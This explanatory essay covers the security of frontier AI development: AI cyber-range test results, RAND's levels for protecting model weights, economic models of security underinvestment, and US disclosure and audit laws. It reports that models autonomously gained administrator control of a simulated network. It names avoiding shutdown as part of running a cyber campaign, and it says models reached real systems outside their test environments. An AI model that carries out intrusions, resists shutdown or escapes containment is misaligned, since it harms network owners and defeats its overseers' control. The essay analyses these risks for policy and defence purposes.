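# Secure-by-design AI development and the gap between market incentives and security

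## AI systems that can hack on their own, and what has to be secured

Secure by design is an approach to building computer systems that treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and holds the maker, not the user, responsible for it. The idea comes from ordinary software, but it now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the strongest AI systems can break into computer networks with little or no human help. The few private companies that build these systems largely decide for themselves how much to spend on protecting them. Critics claim that the companies, left to the market, spend less than society would want, and some propose that governments correct the shortfall through joint projects with industry or conditions attached to public money. Others dispute that there is a shortfall, object to the proposed remedies, or both.

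### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Makers issue patches for known flaws, so an old flaw mostly threatens machines that nobody has updated. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even fully updated machines are exposed.

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, which are adjusted during training on enormous amounts of text and other data until the model performs well. The final numbers are called the model weights. The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with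 a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and avoids the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers. Companies that train models at or near the leading edge of capability are called frontier developers.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits, an agent can run a command, read the result, choose what to try next, and repeat this for hours.

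Autonomous cyber capability is an AI system's ability to plan and carry out a multi-step computer intrusion without a person directing each step. This capability comes in degrees, and a system at the high end would keep up a campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months, doing at least the work of ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to $1 million. It would need skill at breaking in and the ability to run an operation, which includes keeping its own computers going, paying for them, coordinating many copies and avoiding shutdown. A test that reveals a great deal about a model's skill at breaking in can still show almost nothing about its ability to run an operation.

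### Where the capability stands

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published results from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range, which imitates a small, weakly defended company, only that April.

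Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems, where nobody had planted a vulnerability for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

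Several of the conditions helped the models. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to an attack in progress. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems had no patches from September 2026 onwards. An error in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The network also had no real users and none of the old equipment that gives attackers easy openings elsewhere.

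AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models in public use, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) cautions. But this is the right condition to test for the question of theft, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Zero Energy gives a fair idea of the capabilities that person would have.

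The lack of defenders is probably the largest reason for caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports uneven scores on single tasks in the firm's own trials. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for its predecessor, and had no success against fully hardened targets. An organisation with an alert security team may therefore still catch an attacker of this kind. Many regional utilities and hospitals have struggled to keep up with ordinary good practice, and their networks may be easier targets than Zero Energy.

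Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety policy. A model meets this threshold if it can find and build working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in one of OpenAI's tests, which contained 20 severe vulnerabilities, the model also discovered and used two zero-days, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

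One rough way to estimate when AI systems could carry out a campaign that lasts for months is to take the longest task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need for it, and project how that length will grow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that it doubles about every seven months for software engineering; it stood at 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. For cyber tasks, AISI found a length of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025 and a doubling time of roughly eight months. If a full campaign takes a month of expert work, or 192 hours, models would reach that length in late 2028 on the software trend, after 4.9 more doublings, and in the second quarter of 2030 on the cyber trend, after 7.2.

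These dates are uncertain, partly because they assume the model succeeds only half the time, which is not much use to an attacker who gets one chance. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, GPT-5.2's figure falls to 55 minutes. The doubling may also speed up or slow down. Zero Energy is hard to place on either curve because 15.4 hours is the machine's time, not an expert's. Still, the cyber trend implies tasks of about six expert hours by December 2026, and a hardened network with no planted entrance would probably take a human expert longer than that. If so, the models' skill at breaking in is ahead of the 2030 schedule. The Zero Energy result does not show whether the models could run an operation, because they did not have to find or pay for their own computers, or keep their access while a team tried to remove them.

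Attacks outside the laboratory have been less exotic. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that a year later attacks had still not risen to match the record pace at which software makers were issuing patches. By late November, however, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to widely available hacking software, which they combined with cheap open models (whose weights anyone may download) or with illegally resold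 access. On that account, the attackers did not need to steal a frontier model.

### What has to be secured

A frontier developer has four things to protect:

- the model weights, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards;
- its own working and test systems, which hold its code and research and which run new models before anyone has finished checking them;
- the released model or agent, which a customer may misuse and an outsider may manipulate;
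- the code that the model writes, since a flaw in it can end up in the products of any company that uses the model.

Test environments also have to be secured, both to contain the model and to keep intruders out. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems outside the test environment during security tests, mostly by simple methods.

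RAND's study is the usual yardstick for the security of weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, some of which involve bribery or physical entry rather than hacking. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system's defences can probably stop. The right-hand column below gives the most resources each kind of attacker can put into a single operation.

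| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | People and money behind the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | 1 person, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | 1 person, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, and by insiders such as disgruntled employees | 10 people, $1 million |
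| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | 100 people, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, $1 billion |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below. The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it looks, because SL2 assumes that employees won't steal, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a certification standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since made a first attempt to write out requirements for the top level, and one proposal would tie government contracts to SL4 or SL5.

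The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL5 and still sell an agent that a customer can use to attack somebody else's network. It also doesn't cover the developer's know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting that know-how. Finally, the scale grades attackers partly by their budgets, on the assumption that skill is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 run on Zero Energy would fit within an amateur's budget. If models of that strength become available without safeguards, the defences that now stop amateurs may no longer be enough.

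### The early internet and the argument for intervention

Security has lagged behind capability before. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to protect them. Capability was fairly easy to measure and demonstrate, while security was harder to quantify and often came second. Large breaches eventually forced changes, including safer ways of writing software, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and insurance against attacks. The National Academies conclude from this history that vulnerabilities can persist for a long time once capability has outpaced security, and that closing the gap depends on aligning incentives through regulation, markets and institutional norms.

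The present case is worse because the United States depends far more on digital systems than it did 25 years ago, and AI capabilities are spreading faster than the early internet did. Measurement is again a problem, since there is no widely accepted method for evaluating what AI systems can do in attack or defence. The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because AI can more readily speed up finding and exploiting a flaw than coordinating its repair across an organisation. They think defenders could have the advantage in the longer term.

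The comparison leaves open whether governments should step in. Insurance is a market mechanism, and people who trust markets can fairly point out that the industry did improve. But it improved only after a good deal of damage, so the history is stronger evidence against waiting for the market than for it.

The case for intervention in AI security comes down to four premises:

1. The theft, misuse or escape of AI systems with autonomous cyber capability harms people outside the company that built them.
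2. Developers do not bear that loss in full, buyers cannot see how secure a system is, and rivals gain when a developer delays a product to secure it.
3. Developers therefore underinvest in security, which means that they spend less than would minimise the total cost to everyone affected, counting both the spending and the expected losses.
4. Public-private partnerships, security conditions on funding and contracts, and secure-by-design practice can close the gap at an acceptable cost.

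Premise 1 is the least controversial of the four, although the evidence for it so far comes more from what the systems can do in tests than from damage traced to a stolen or escaped frontier model.

Most of the disagreement is over the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Model weights are expensive to make, so a developer might have good reason to defend them strongly even if it cared only about its own losses. A breach also doesn't prove that a developer spent too little on security, because some breaches would cost more to prevent than the damage they cause. Establishing premise 3 requires evidence about how much developers spend, how much protection that spending provides and what further protection would cost.

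Premise 4 could be false even if the other three are true. A badly written condition might produce paperwork without improving security, or it might burden the few companies it covers while attackers keep using open models it does not cover.

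## Why a firm spends too little on security when others bear the loss

A firm pays the whole cost of its security but may bear only part of the loss when that security fails. If it weighs its spending against its own loss alone, it will spend less than it would if it counted everyone's. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) gives the standard view, that attacks "impose externalities that may lead to rational underinvestment in cybersecurity". A firm can underinvest in this way without being careless or badly informed. Depending on the numbers, the underinvestment can be enormous or barely worth correcting.

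### The Gordon-Loeb model

The usual starting point is the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In it, a firm decides how much to add to its existing security to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. If the firm adds nothing, an attack succeeds with probability v. The firm cannot change the chance of an attack, so Gordon and Loeb multiply that chance by the money a breach would cost and call the product L.

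Spending an amount z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z). Each extra dollar helps less than the last, and no finite sum brings the probability to zero. The firm chooses the z that minimizes its total expected cost, z + S(z)L, so it keeps spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

To get an actual figure, one needs a formula for S(z). A simple one from Gordon and Loeb's paper is S(z) = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is then z + vL/(az + 1). Setting its derivative to zero gives (az + 1)² = avL, and so the best spending is

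z = (√(avL) − 1) / a.

If avL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar. Above 1, the amount it should spend grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars. Suppose that an attack on a developer is certain, that it has a 10% chance of succeeding without further security (v = 0.1), and that a = 0.1. A breach would cost the developer 1,000 and everyone, including the developer, a total of 10,000.

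A developer that counts only its own loss has avL = 10, so it spends about 22, which cuts the chance of a breach to 3.2%. If it counted everyone's loss, avL would be 100, and it would spend 90, which would cut the chance to 1%.

The total cost to society is the developer's spending plus everyone's expected loss. It is about 338 when the developer spends 22 (22 + 316), and 190 when it spends 90 (90 + 100). So the developer underinvests by about 68, which leaves society about 148 worse off. Spending 22 instead of 90 leaves the developer about 47 better off and outsiders about 195 worse off.

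These results depend heavily on the share of the loss the developer bears. The table varies only that share.

| Developer's share of the 10,000 loss | Spending | Chance of a breach | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90 | 1.0% | 190 |
| 50% | 61 | 1.4% | 202 |
| 25% | 40 | 2.0% | 240 |
| 10% | 22 | 3.2% | 338 |
| 1% | 0 | 10.0% | 1,000 |

A developer that bears half the loss spends a third less than it should, but the total cost rises by only about 6%, because the last 29 million would have bought little extra security. At a share of 1%, the developer spends nothing extra, and the total cost is more than five times what it could be. A case for intervention therefore has to show both that a breach would hurt outsiders and that the developer's share of the loss is small.

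### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved, for two families of formulas for S(z), that a firm should never spend more on security than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss it would expect if it added no security. For the formula in the example, the limit is 25%.

The illustrative developer's own expected loss is 100, so under either family its self-interest could never justify spending more than 37, however effective security became. A 2015 University of Maryland report, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, extends the model to externalities. Including outsiders' losses in the same formula raises the ceiling on what the firm should spend for society's sake by 37% of their expected loss, from 37 to 368 in the example. The best spending for society is 90, well below that ceiling.

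Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% figure held for every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He looked at threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough, then adjusted the formula slightly to fit the original assumptions. The best level of spending can then come close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one also drops a technical requirement about how smoothly the curve bends. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed further from the original assumptions.

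Willemson also points out that we have no reason to think either of the original families describes a real system. I doubt anyone knows S(z) for a frontier developer, so the figures above illustrate the argument but are not a guide to how much a developer should spend.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes, but most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. If the theft of a powerful model could be catastrophic, society would want more security than their formula gives.

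### Protection that comes in large steps

The smooth curve is also misleading where a defence works only once it is nearly complete. This is plausibly true of defences against the most capable states. If a developer hardens its network but does little to prevent bribery or physical entry, a well-funded intelligence service can still get in by those routes.

Suppose, again with invented figures in millions, that a state has a 5% chance of stealing the weights. A complete protection programme costs 300 and cuts the chance to 1%, while anything less has no effect. The programme therefore reduces the expected loss by 4% of the cost of a breach. The developer would lose 1,000 in a breach, so the reduction is worth only 40 to it and it spends nothing. Society as a whole would lose 10,000, which makes the reduction worth 400, more than the programme costs, so someone should pay for it.

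The programme pays for itself only when the loss is above 7,500. A developer that bore half of the social loss would still spend nothing on it, whereas on the smooth curve the same developer came within 6% of the best outcome. If it bore three-quarters of the loss, it would spend the full 300. A policy that makes developers bear somewhat more of the loss could therefore work well against ordinary criminals but have no effect on security against states. If a theft would cost the developer itself more than 7,500, it would buy the whole programme without such a policy, and there would be no underinvestment to correct.

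Gordon and Loeb noted that a firm would invest nothing in new security if the fixed cost were large enough. But they defended the smooth curve as a reasonable first approximation, since a firm can usually break its spending into small pieces. This is fair for much of security. Even RAND's security levels build on one another, so a developer working toward SL5 gains protection against lesser attackers along the way.

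The best level of spending can also jump because attackers make choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the original model. The defender's best spending then switches abruptly between "all in" and "none" as the system's initial vulnerability changes, and it can equal the entire potential loss. The original model's recommended spending is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

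### What the theft of weights costs their owner

It is unclear whether the developer's share of the loss is small, but the developer does have a lot of its own money at stake. The weights may bring it billions in sales, far more than they cost to train.

A thief who steals a model's weights takes a copy, so the developer can go on selling access to the original, and its loss depends on what the thief does with the copy. A competitor that sold cheap access to the stolen model would take the developer's customers, and the loss could approach the full value of the weights. An intelligence service that used the model to attack foreign networks would take no customers, and the developer might never learn of the theft. A criminal group that used it to attack hospitals might expose the developer to lawsuits and damage its reputation, but only if investigators traced the attacks to the stolen copy.

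A developer thus has the strongest incentive to guard against commercial theft and the weakest to guard against the thieves who would do the most public harm. The same defences often stop both, so a developer that protects itself well against a competitor's spies is also better protected against a criminal gang. But some measures are needed only against a top-priority state operation, and a developer with only a commercial motive may not pay for those.

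A developer's loss from theft can exceed society's loss. If a competitor sells the stolen model at a low price, customers pay less, so they gain part of what the developer loses. The developer might then spend more on preventing that kind of theft than society would, at least in the short run. In the long run, if theft became routine, nobody would pay to train expensive models, and society would lose too.

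A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so others bear the rest of a larger loss even if the law makes the company liable for all of it. But a stolen model adds harm only while it is better than the models attackers can already download. If open models catch up in a few months, the social loss from one theft is smaller than it first appears. My guess, based on incentives rather than measurements, is that the developer bears a small share of the loss when a state steals a model and a fairly large share when a competitor does.

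Ordinary software offers some evidence of how unevenly losses can fall. *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, a paper by Khalid, a public policy student, discusses the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system. The attack compromised more than 30,000 US organisations and cost Microsoft's clients an estimated $2.5 billion, while Microsoft's own losses were mainly damage to its reputation and the cost of making patches. However, most of the victims were customers, and customers who can judge security can refuse to buy a weak product.

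The 2017 NotPetya attack is closer to a pure externality. The malware spread through an update to accounting software in a campaign aimed at Ukraine, then halted port operations worldwide at the shipping company Maersk. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Khalid concludes that the software's maker had underinvested in security, but the size of the damage alone can't establish that.

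### When security depends on other firms

A developer's risk also depends on other firms' security, which the analysis so far has left out. Firms share suppliers, contractors and software, so one firm's weakness can expose another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this problem using airlines that must decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

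Their numerical example has two identical airlines. Screening costs 185, and the loss of a plane costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 10% chance of a bomb arriving in a transferred bag. (The probabilities are deliberately unrealistic.)

If the other airline screens, spending 185 on screening avoids an expected loss of 200, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline does not, screening still leaves the 10% risk from transferred bags, so the total expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without. The benefit of screening has fallen from 200 to 180, less than the 185 it costs, because a transferred bomb would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore does whatever the other does. Both outcomes are stable, though the expected cost to each airline is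 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

Kunreuther and Heal apply the same reasoning to computer networks, where an intruder who reaches one machine can often compromise the rest easily. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the incentive to secure any one of them approaches zero. But in their model, once enough firms invest in security, the others will want to follow. A policy may then only need to get firms to start investing, after which self-interest keeps them investing.

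The airline analogy partly fits AI developers. If two developers have models of similar strength, the theft of either one may do most of the harm that the theft of both would, so society gains less from securing only one. But each developer still has its own weights to lose, so it has a reason to protect them even if its rival is careless. I therefore think an outcome where nobody invests in security is less likely among developers than among Kunreuther and Heal's airlines.

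How much the parties underinvest also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares a few simple cases, including one where security depends on total effort, as the strength of a city wall depends on the combined work of its builders. In this case, whoever gains most relative to their costs does all the work, and everyone else contributes nothing. Total effort is always too low, and when the parties are identical, the shortfall grows with their number.

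In another case, security depends on the weakest link, as when several parties each build part of a wall and attackers climb it at its lowest point. No party gains by building higher than the lowest section, so the wall can end up at any height from zero to some maximum. If the parties are identical and reach that maximum, they do not underinvest, however many of them there are. If their costs differ, the party with the highest costs sets the height for everyone, and the wall is too low.

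Finding flaws in open-source software that everyone uses looks like a case of total effort. Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals looks more like a weakest-link problem, since a thief needs to steal only one developer's model. Varian's result for identical parties is only partly reassuring here, because it assumes that the parties who make the effort also receive all of the benefit. The model leaves out hospitals and water companies, which would suffer if an AI model were stolen but have no say in how developers protect it. The result shows at most that developers might protect one another adequately.

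### Trailing-edge organisations

Much of the loss from a stolen or misused model would probably fall on organisations with weak defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

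Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect could be a reasonable gamble. Most steps of an attack required a skilled human, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies, so an unremarkable company could expect not to be attacked. The Gordon-Loeb model gives the same answer. Suppose a company would lose $400,000 in a breach and has a 20% chance of being attacked, with v = 0.5 and a = 0.02 per thousand dollars. Then L is $80,000, avL is 0.8, and the company should spend nothing extra.

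AI changes the chance of an attack. If an attack on this company became certain, avL would rise to 4 and the company should spend $50,000, which would cut its chance of being breached from 50% to 25%. Murphy and Stone expect attacks to multiply because an AI system can run much of an operation without supervision and people with little technical knowledge can now attempt one. They also expect attacks to become harder to trace, which weakens the threat of prosecution. A developer would also fear blame for a stolen model less if the theft were harder to trace.

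Varian's short analysis of attackers fits this change. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender must make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker continues anyway. When an attack becomes cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 run on Zero Energy suggests it can, some organisations will move from the first situation to the second without having changed anything themselves.

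Firms may also be slow to respond. An audit at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, found eight deficiencies in how it managed patches, but the company had not fixed them when attackers broke in through an unpatched program in May 2017. The attackers stole records on about 148 million people, and Equifax didn't notice for 76 days. In *Who Pays?*, an article for the US think tank CSIS, Surnow puts the company's costs at $221.5 million in the short term and $575–700 million in legal settlements, plus at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Equifax had plenty of its own money at stake, so externalities can't be the whole explanation, and bad management can lead to too little security even when the incentives are right.

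The harm from such failures often spreads well beyond the organisation concerned. WannaCry, another 2017 attack, caused more than $4 billion in losses worldwide and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom, and no single victim's loss came close to the total.

This complicates the case against AI developers, since some of the harm from a stolen model would be due to other people's neglect. Patching a hospital's computers might be cheaper than guarding a developer's weights against a state. But there are only a few frontier developers and an enormous number of organisations with outdated systems, and many of those organisations would need years to modernise. Society probably needs both kinds of spending, and the right amount of each depends on how much is spent on the other.

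### Model providers and the firms that build on them

A developer can also spend too little because other firms receive part of the benefit, even if nobody outside the market is harmed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The chatbots sometimes cause accidents, for example by giving customers bad legal advice, and the agencies bear the cost.

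In the model, the provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, and each firm decides whether to invest further in its own version before competing for customers. The provider's investment makes the product safer for all the firms, while a firm's own investment helps only that firm.

Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Winning that business is worth paying for to the firm, but it doesn't raise the combined profit. More competition doesn't always produce more safety, however. It also reduces firms' profits, and in some conditions total investment falls.

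The provider may invest too little in safety, even by the industry's own standard, because it has to bargain for its fee and receives only part of the value that a safer AI model adds for the firms. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they negotiate separately and have no way to do so. In Tsoy's model, a required minimum level of safety raises investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

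The provider resembles a frontier developer, so the result gives limited support to premise 3. Tsoy studies lower-impact accidents, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. A determined attacker who looks for the weakest point does not behave like a random error. The main analysis also excludes direct harm to consumers from its measure of welfare, so the provider's underinvestment there does not result from losses to outsiders, which would be additional.

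### The benefit to outside defenders

A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can also help outsiders, a benefit that the calculation so far leaves out. Surnow reports that large technology companies using Anthropic's Claude Mythos found zero-days at five to ten times their previous rate, and discovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Once a company patches a flaw in a widely used product, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including people who have never paid Anthropic anything. A developer does not capture all of this benefit, just as it does not bear all of the loss from a theft.

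A security measure is less worthwhile if it delays a model that outside defenders could use to prevent attacks. In the worked example, raising the developer's spending from 22 million to 90 million saves society about 148 million. If the extra security also delayed the model, and the delay cost outside defenders more than 148 million in preventable attacks, the developer would have been right to stop at 22 million.

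But only some security measures limit defenders' access to a model. A developer can protect the weights better and still let defenders use the model by running it for them on its own computers. Restricting who may use the model does keep some defenders out. For the first two months, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. The number later rose to about 200, most of them large multinational companies. Surnow warns that smaller and foreign firms may go without the best defensive tools, and suggests that developers or trusted third parties could scan these firms' networks without handing over the model.

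The benefits also don't reach everyone quickly. Many of the flaws AI has found are still unfixed, and Murphy and Stone point out that attacks often succeed long after a patch exists. Trailing-edge organisations can gain indirectly when their suppliers use AI to write safer software, but they will find it harder to use AI to keep track of their own machines or spot intruders, because each company has to fit those tools to its own systems. Attackers don't face the same delay, and according to Surnow, the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

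## Why buyers cannot tell secure AI systems from insecure ones

A customer who can judge a product's security can refuse to buy a weak one, which gives the maker a reason to invest in security even if no law requires it. Premise 2 is that buyers of AI systems mostly can't judge how secure a system is. If so, a developer may underinvest even in protection that its customers would pay for.

### The market for lemons

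The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad one) but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Security specialists often complained that the products they had to work with were cheap and bad. Anderson pointed out that the argument predicts this, because price and quality both fall when buyers know less than sellers.

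Suppose, using invented figures, that buyers value a secure product at 120 and an insecure one at 80, and that the two cost 110 and 75 to make. Security is worth having because it adds 40 to the value and only 35 to the cost. But if half the products are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will offer 100. Makers of secure products would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then work out that only insecure products remain and offer 80, which gives the remaining makers a profit of 5 per sale. Buyers can no longer get the product they would have preferred, even though no seller has lied.

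The outcome depends on how many products are secure at the start. If three-quarters of them are, buyers will offer 110, which is just enough for a secure maker to stay in the market. Even then, a maker that drops the security saves 35, and the price hardly changes as long as there are many makers and nobody notices.

The few frontier developers sell to the same customers year after year, so one caught neglecting security could lose far more than it had saved. Akerlof listed brand names among the things that keep markets working when buyers cannot judge quality. But a reputation depends on customers eventually discovering poor quality, as the owner of a bad car does, and AI customers may never hear that a developer's model weights were stolen.

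A certificate that only secure products could obtain would also solve the problem, if it were cheap enough. The secure maker could then charge 120 and earn 10 per unit before paying for the certificate. Switching to the insecure product would earn it 5, so it would pay up to 5 per unit for the certificate. A certificate that some insecure products also obtain is worth less. If secure and insecure products are equally common and more than a third of the insecure ones are certified, the average certified product is worth less than 110, and the secure maker leaves again.

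### What an AI developer can prove

An AI developer that published its network layout, monitoring rules and remaining weak points would help attackers, whereas a carmaker can publish its crash-test results without making its cars more dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this security risk as one reason the company can't share everything relevant to safety. The other is that some of the information, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive.

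Even a developer willing to disclose everything would have trouble proving its security level. There is no certification for RAND's scale, and nobody can run a realistic test for SL5 because it would take the resources of a major state. A record with no known thefts proves little, since the most capable thieves are the least likely to be noticed. A developer can show that it has bought particular defences, but this doesn't show that they work. Outside estimates of each developer's security level are therefore rough.

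AI systems also differ from Akerlof's used cars in a way that weakens the analogy. The owner of a lemon knows it is one, but an AI developer doesn't know about the zero-days in its own systems, even though it knows whether it vets its staff and encrypts its weights. Part of the problem is therefore ignorance that buyer and seller share. Disclosure can give buyers only what the developer already knows, and finding the other vulnerabilities requires someone to attack the system.

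There are still no methods for assessing the security of AI systems in a comparable way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's greatest needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired attackers test a system, came second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from its recommendations. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, but hardly to doubt that the protocols are missing, since developers admit to a similar gap. OpenAI answered critics of its outside assessments by saying that no standards for such work exist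 yet, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Disclosure and audit laws

Three American states have passed laws that make large frontier developers disclose some information about their safety and security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty, which makes the framework more credible than an advertisement. However, readers can learn only roughly what the developer's policy on weights contains, and not which attackers it would stop.

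SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft on that ground, even if it noticed. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so officials learn more from them than buyers do.

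New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. That fine is unlikely to change how much a developer spends on security, though the publicity might.

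Neither law requires an outsider to check whether the developer does what its framework promises, but Illinois's SB 315 does. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much an audit reveals will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, a company could do well by keeping a modest promise. A developer that promised SL4 protection and just missed it could look worse than one that promised SL2 and met it, so developers might learn to promise less.

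### Assessors inside the company

An outsider who works inside the company can read confidential documents and publish only a judgment, which avoids much of the secrecy problem. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

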